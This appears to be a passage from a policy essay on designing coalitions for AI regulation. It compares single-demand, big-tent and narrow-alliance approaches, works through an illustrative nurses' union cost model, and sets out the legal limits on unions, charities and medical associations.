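In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht applies his warning about stronger partners to this kind of bill. He expects safety advocates might get a pause in the United States but lose the ban on exporting advanced chips, which is meant to stop development from moving abroad. He also thinks politicians who want a victory before the presidential primaries won't wait for an international treaty.

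A commenter on *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, a reply on LessWrong, pointed out that the bill already includes an export ban. Leicht's prediction is about what would survive the bargaining, so this does not refute it. But the ban shows another drawback of bundling. Countries would need laws protecting humanity from existential risks, laws protecting workers and laws protecting the environment, and the ban would apply to any country that lacks any of these. A country that passed a strict AI safety law but kept weak labour laws still could not buy the chips, so it would have less reason to pass the safety law.

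A partner may also leave because of something its allies do outside the shared programme. The Laborers' International Union of North America (LIUNA) belonged to the BlueGreen Alliance, which brings unions and environmental groups together to promote green jobs. It left in January 2012 because some other members had opposed the Keystone XL oil pipeline. LIUNA (2012) said that 1.3 million construction workers were unemployed and called the pipeline "a lifeline". The union favoured climate legislation and said it had supported tighter limits on carbon emissions than other unions had. It also praised the alliance's staff, but it would not stay allied with groups that opposed work for its members. Partners could reduce this risk by agreeing at the start which of each other's projects they will not campaign against.

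A merger is the hardest arrangement to leave, because the partners would have to divide the staff, money and membership list again. Humans in Control, an American group founded in January 2026, avoids some of this difficulty by starting as one organisation. It campaigns on jobs, scams, surveillance and child safety alongside catastrophic risk, and its main goal is an international agreement not to build AI that people cannot control, so volunteers can see both causes before they join. But a volunteer who joined because of scams has no separate organisation to return to if the leaders spend most of 2028 on the agreement. The group says it is too early to tell whether its volunteers will stay and build teams that can run without close direction from staff.

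### Three designs for an AI coalition

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a coalition with one demand, a ban on superintelligence. In *Keep the Coalition Large*, a page on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they reject a simpler "anti-AI" message that would also oppose AI art or robotic weapons. They want people who disagree about drones, self-driving cars and AI in schools to work together, and argue that "nothing should be packaged with the survival of humanity". Supporters can still campaign separately on other issues.

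Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union saw each other as terrible threats but still set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow and cooperated on non-proliferation treaties. The comparison supports cooperation between opponents, but those governments already agreed that nuclear war was a serious danger, and they controlled the weapons. Many of the people Yudkowsky and Soares hope to recruit do not yet believe that superintelligence would kill them, and none of them controls it.

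This design assumes that enough people will come to fear extinction for its own sake, although extinction has done worst in tests of short messages. It also assumes that there is too little time to settle other disputes about AI first. A nurses' union could join without changing its position on hospital software, but the coalition would not help it with that software.

PauseAI US also has one main demand, a pause in developing the most powerful systems, but it recruits people through whatever worries them about AI. Its supporters include actors worried about digital copies of themselves, climate campaigners and people who fear extinction. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Felix de Simone, an organising director, describes the group as a big tent for anyone who agrees with its proposed solutions. He believes most Americans already favour a pause and that the group's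 job is to turn this support into action.

The design works only if a pause would address each of those worries. Stopping the development of larger models would do little for an illustrator losing work to an image generator already on sale. Someone who joined to protect her job might also leave if a company promised not to replace her. De Simone wants to keep the issue from dividing the parties as climate change has, but a group that welcomes every reason for opposing AI will have members who give partisan reasons in public.

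A mass movement may also take longer than its members think they have. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, finds hope in the British campaign against slavery, which changed public opinion quickly. But the law against the slave trade came 20 years after the main abolitionist committee was founded in 1787, and ending slavery itself took about three more decades. Transformer notes that this pace would be too slow for anyone who expects very powerful AI soon.

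Leicht prefers narrow organisations, each representing a group such as workers, artists or young people, that would form alliances from one policy fight to the next. Leicht gives the example of Encode, a youth organisation that made progress by working on a law about child sexual abuse material. Legislators can easily see whom a narrow organisation represents, and a scandal in one organisation is less likely to damage the others.

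In March 2026, an alliance of this kind, made up of child-safety advocates, civil society groups and technology policy organisations, wrote to OpenAI asking it to withdraw its proposed ballot measure on children's AI safety in California. EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation that signed the letter, objected that the measure's protections were too narrow and that it would limit families' ability to sue. The groups could make this demand without sharing a position on superintelligence.

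Leicht assumes that the public already supports regulating AI and that policymakers have time to proceed in steps. He would begin with transparency rules, then build a market for independent audits, and use what the auditors learn to design narrower laws. He thinks the plan could be in place within months to years, which people who expect a catastrophe before the last step will find much too slow.

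His design is also vulnerable to guilt by association, a weakness he identified in mass movements. He argues that narrow groups suffer less from it when the public does not see them as mainly concerned with AI safety. This works if a group of artists really is campaigning for artists. But if donors secretly support the group to prevent extinction, exposure of that support could damage it as much as OpenAI's hidden funding damaged the children's coalition.

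The three designs would lead to different responses to the same offer from Congress. If Congress proposed a strict limit on training new models but nothing for workers, Yudkowsky and Soares's coalition could accept. So could PauseAI US, though it might lose members who had joined out of concern for their jobs. In Leicht's alliance, the workers' organisation would have little reason to support the deal. If Congress instead offered strong workplace rules and no limit on training, the workers could accept and leave the alliance, while the other two groups would get nothing they had asked for.

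### An illustrative nurses' union

Suppose a nurses' union has 2,000 members who volunteer regularly and 400 staff hours a month. Signing a statement on superintelligence takes 10 of those hours and loses the union 1% of those volunteers. A joint campaign takes 120 hours a month and loses 5%, but brings in 300 new volunteers. These numbers are invented, and the results depend heavily on them.

| Illustrative result | No action | Statement | Joint campaign |
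|---|---|---|---|
| Original active members | 2,000 | 1,980 | 1,900 |
| New volunteers | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| Total volunteers | 2,000 | 1,980 | 2,200 |
| Staff hours left for other work | 400 | 390 | 280 |

The campaign could leave the union larger but less able to help nurses. The union gains 200 volunteers overall, or 10%, and would break even on volunteers at 100 recruits. But it gives up 30% of its staff time, and the recruits may have no interest in nursing. If they work only on AI, the union has 1,900 people and 280 staff hours left for pay, staffing and grievances.

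To include staff time in the comparison, suppose each volunteer gives two hours a month. Losing 100 members then costs 200 hours. If a volunteer's hour can replace an hour of staff time, the campaign costs nurses' issues 320 hours a month, which 160 recruits could make up by working only on those issues. In general, the number of recruits needed is:

(*L* + *kS*/*v*) / *f*

Here *L* is the number of members lost, *S* is the staff time used, *v* is the hours each volunteer gives, *k* is the volunteer hours needed to replace one staff hour, and *f* is the share of the recruits' time spent on nurses' issues.

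| Recruits' time spent on nurses' issues | Recruits needed if *k* = 1 | Recruits needed if *k* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 160 | 280 |
| Half | 320 | 560 |
| One-tenth | 1,600 | 2,800 |
| None | No number is enough | No number is enough |

The higher value of *k* is probably more accurate, since a new volunteer can't take over a contract negotiation. At that value, 300 recruits would leave the union better off only if they spent nearly all their time on nurses' issues, which is unlikely for people who joined to campaign on AI.

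The result improves considerably if the joint demand is something nurses already want. If the campaign is for a law that lets nurses overrule hospital software, the 120 staff hours and the recruits' work both serve the union's members. The union then needs only 100 recruits to replace the members it lost, and it would probably lose fewer members.

Outside volunteers can telephone legislators and fill a public meeting, but they cannot vote on a strike or take part in one. If most of the 100 lost members worked at one hospital, the union might be unable to strike there, however many AI campaigners it had recruited. The recruits may also leave when the campaign ends, and the nurses who resigned may not come back.

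### Limits on unions, charities and medical associations

Under American law, a disputed campaign can reduce a union's income from dues, a cost the example leaves out. *Union dues*, guidance from the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), explains that private-sector workers can give up union membership and pay only for work such as bargaining and administering contracts. In a case about a nurses' union at Kent Hospital, the NLRB ruled that workers who do this do not have to pay for lobbying, even when it relates to their terms of employment.

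A nurse who objects to one campaign cannot withhold only that campaign's share of her dues. Suppose she pays $900 a year, of which $720 covers representation and $5 goes to lobbying on AI. To stop paying the $5, she has to leave the union. She would still owe the $720, so the union would lose $180 and an active member. But in just over half of the states, she could pay nothing and still be covered by the contract, as public employees can in every state. A union that expects objections could pay for its AI work from a separate voluntary fund, so that nobody has to resign to avoid supporting it.

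A civil rights charity must consider its legal purposes as well as its supporters. Under the Charity Commission's *Campaigning and political activity guidance for charities*, a charity in England and Wales can campaign to change the law only if this supports its own charitable purposes. Trustees must also weigh the costs and have reason to expect the campaign to be effective. A charity that fights racial discrimination could easily justify campaigning on biased police software, but it could hardly justify a campaign against superintelligence just because it has a stake in human survival, since every charity has that stake.

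The rules also make some mergers impractical. An organisation that exists to change the law cannot be a charity. The courts refused charitable status to a group that sought to end all animal experiments, because it could succeed only through legislation. A group formed solely to win a legal ban on superintelligence would probably fail for the same reason. A civil rights charity could cooperate with such a group but could not adopt its purpose and remain a charity. *Charities and campaigning on political issues guidance*, from the Scottish charity regulator OSCR, adds that a non-charitable partner's links with parties or candidates must not compromise a charity's independence.

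Charities have more freedom when they press companies to change than when they ask Parliament for a new law. The Charity Commission does not count a campaign to change a private company's behaviour as political activity, though the campaign must still serve the charity's purposes. A disability charity could therefore press a developer to fix discriminatory hiring software.

In the United States, lobbying limits can force charities to choose between causes. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* describes an optional test that bases the limit on a charity's total spending on its exempt purposes. A charity that spends $2 million a year can use up to $250,000 of it for lobbying. If it already spends $230,000 lobbying on voting rights bills and adds $60,000 for lobbying on AI, it exceeds the limit by $40,000 and owes a 25% tax on the excess, or $10,000. It can lose its tax exemption if it lobbies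 excessively over four years. The limit cannot exceed $1 million, so a charity that spends $50 million can use only 2% of its budget for lobbying, compared with 12.5% for the smaller one.

This test counts only money. Under the alternative, which bars lobbying from being a "substantial part" of a charity's activities, the IRS also considers volunteers' time. Having 300 volunteers telephone Congress could therefore create a legal problem for a charity under that standard and almost none for one judged only on its spending. Some groups divide the work between two legal entities. Humans in Control has a charitable arm for public education and training, and another arm for work with candidates that the charity cannot legally fund.

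Donors can limit a charity further. A foundation that gives money for voting rights work may refuse to let the charity spend it on AI. Groups can also limit whose money they take. Humans in Control accepts donations from employees of leading AI companies but refuses them from founders and top executives. This excludes the donors with the most control over the companies, although a wealthy engineer could still become important to the group's budget.

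Medical associations depend on their members agreeing about what counts as a medical question. The American Medical Association (2023) sets policy through a House of Delegates. At the November 2023 meeting, some doctors proposed a resolution calling for a ceasefire in Gaza. A former president of the association objected that a geopolitical issue was "in no way the purview of this house", as Common Dreams reports, even though the association had already condemned attacks on hospitals there. Delegates argued the same point in June 2024 and passed a resolution, according to Peoples Dispatch.

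An AI coalition could face the same objection. Delegates might support testing diagnostic software but doubt that a medical association should take a position on superintelligence. Doctors who want to go further can form a separate organisation, as they did over nuclear weapons. Keeping the two separate protects the association's credibility with members and legislators who disagree.

Timing matters too, because an association that misses its June meeting has to wait until November to adopt a new policy, while the Senate rejected the ban on state AI laws within two months of the House vote. An association's leaders can act sooner if the delegates have already agreed on the principle. In November 2023 the American Medical Association's board issued a statement on the violence in Israel and Gaza the day before the delegates met, relying on policy the delegates had passed earlier. Doctors who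 want their association to speak in the next fight over AI would therefore do well to propose a policy before anyone introduces a bill.
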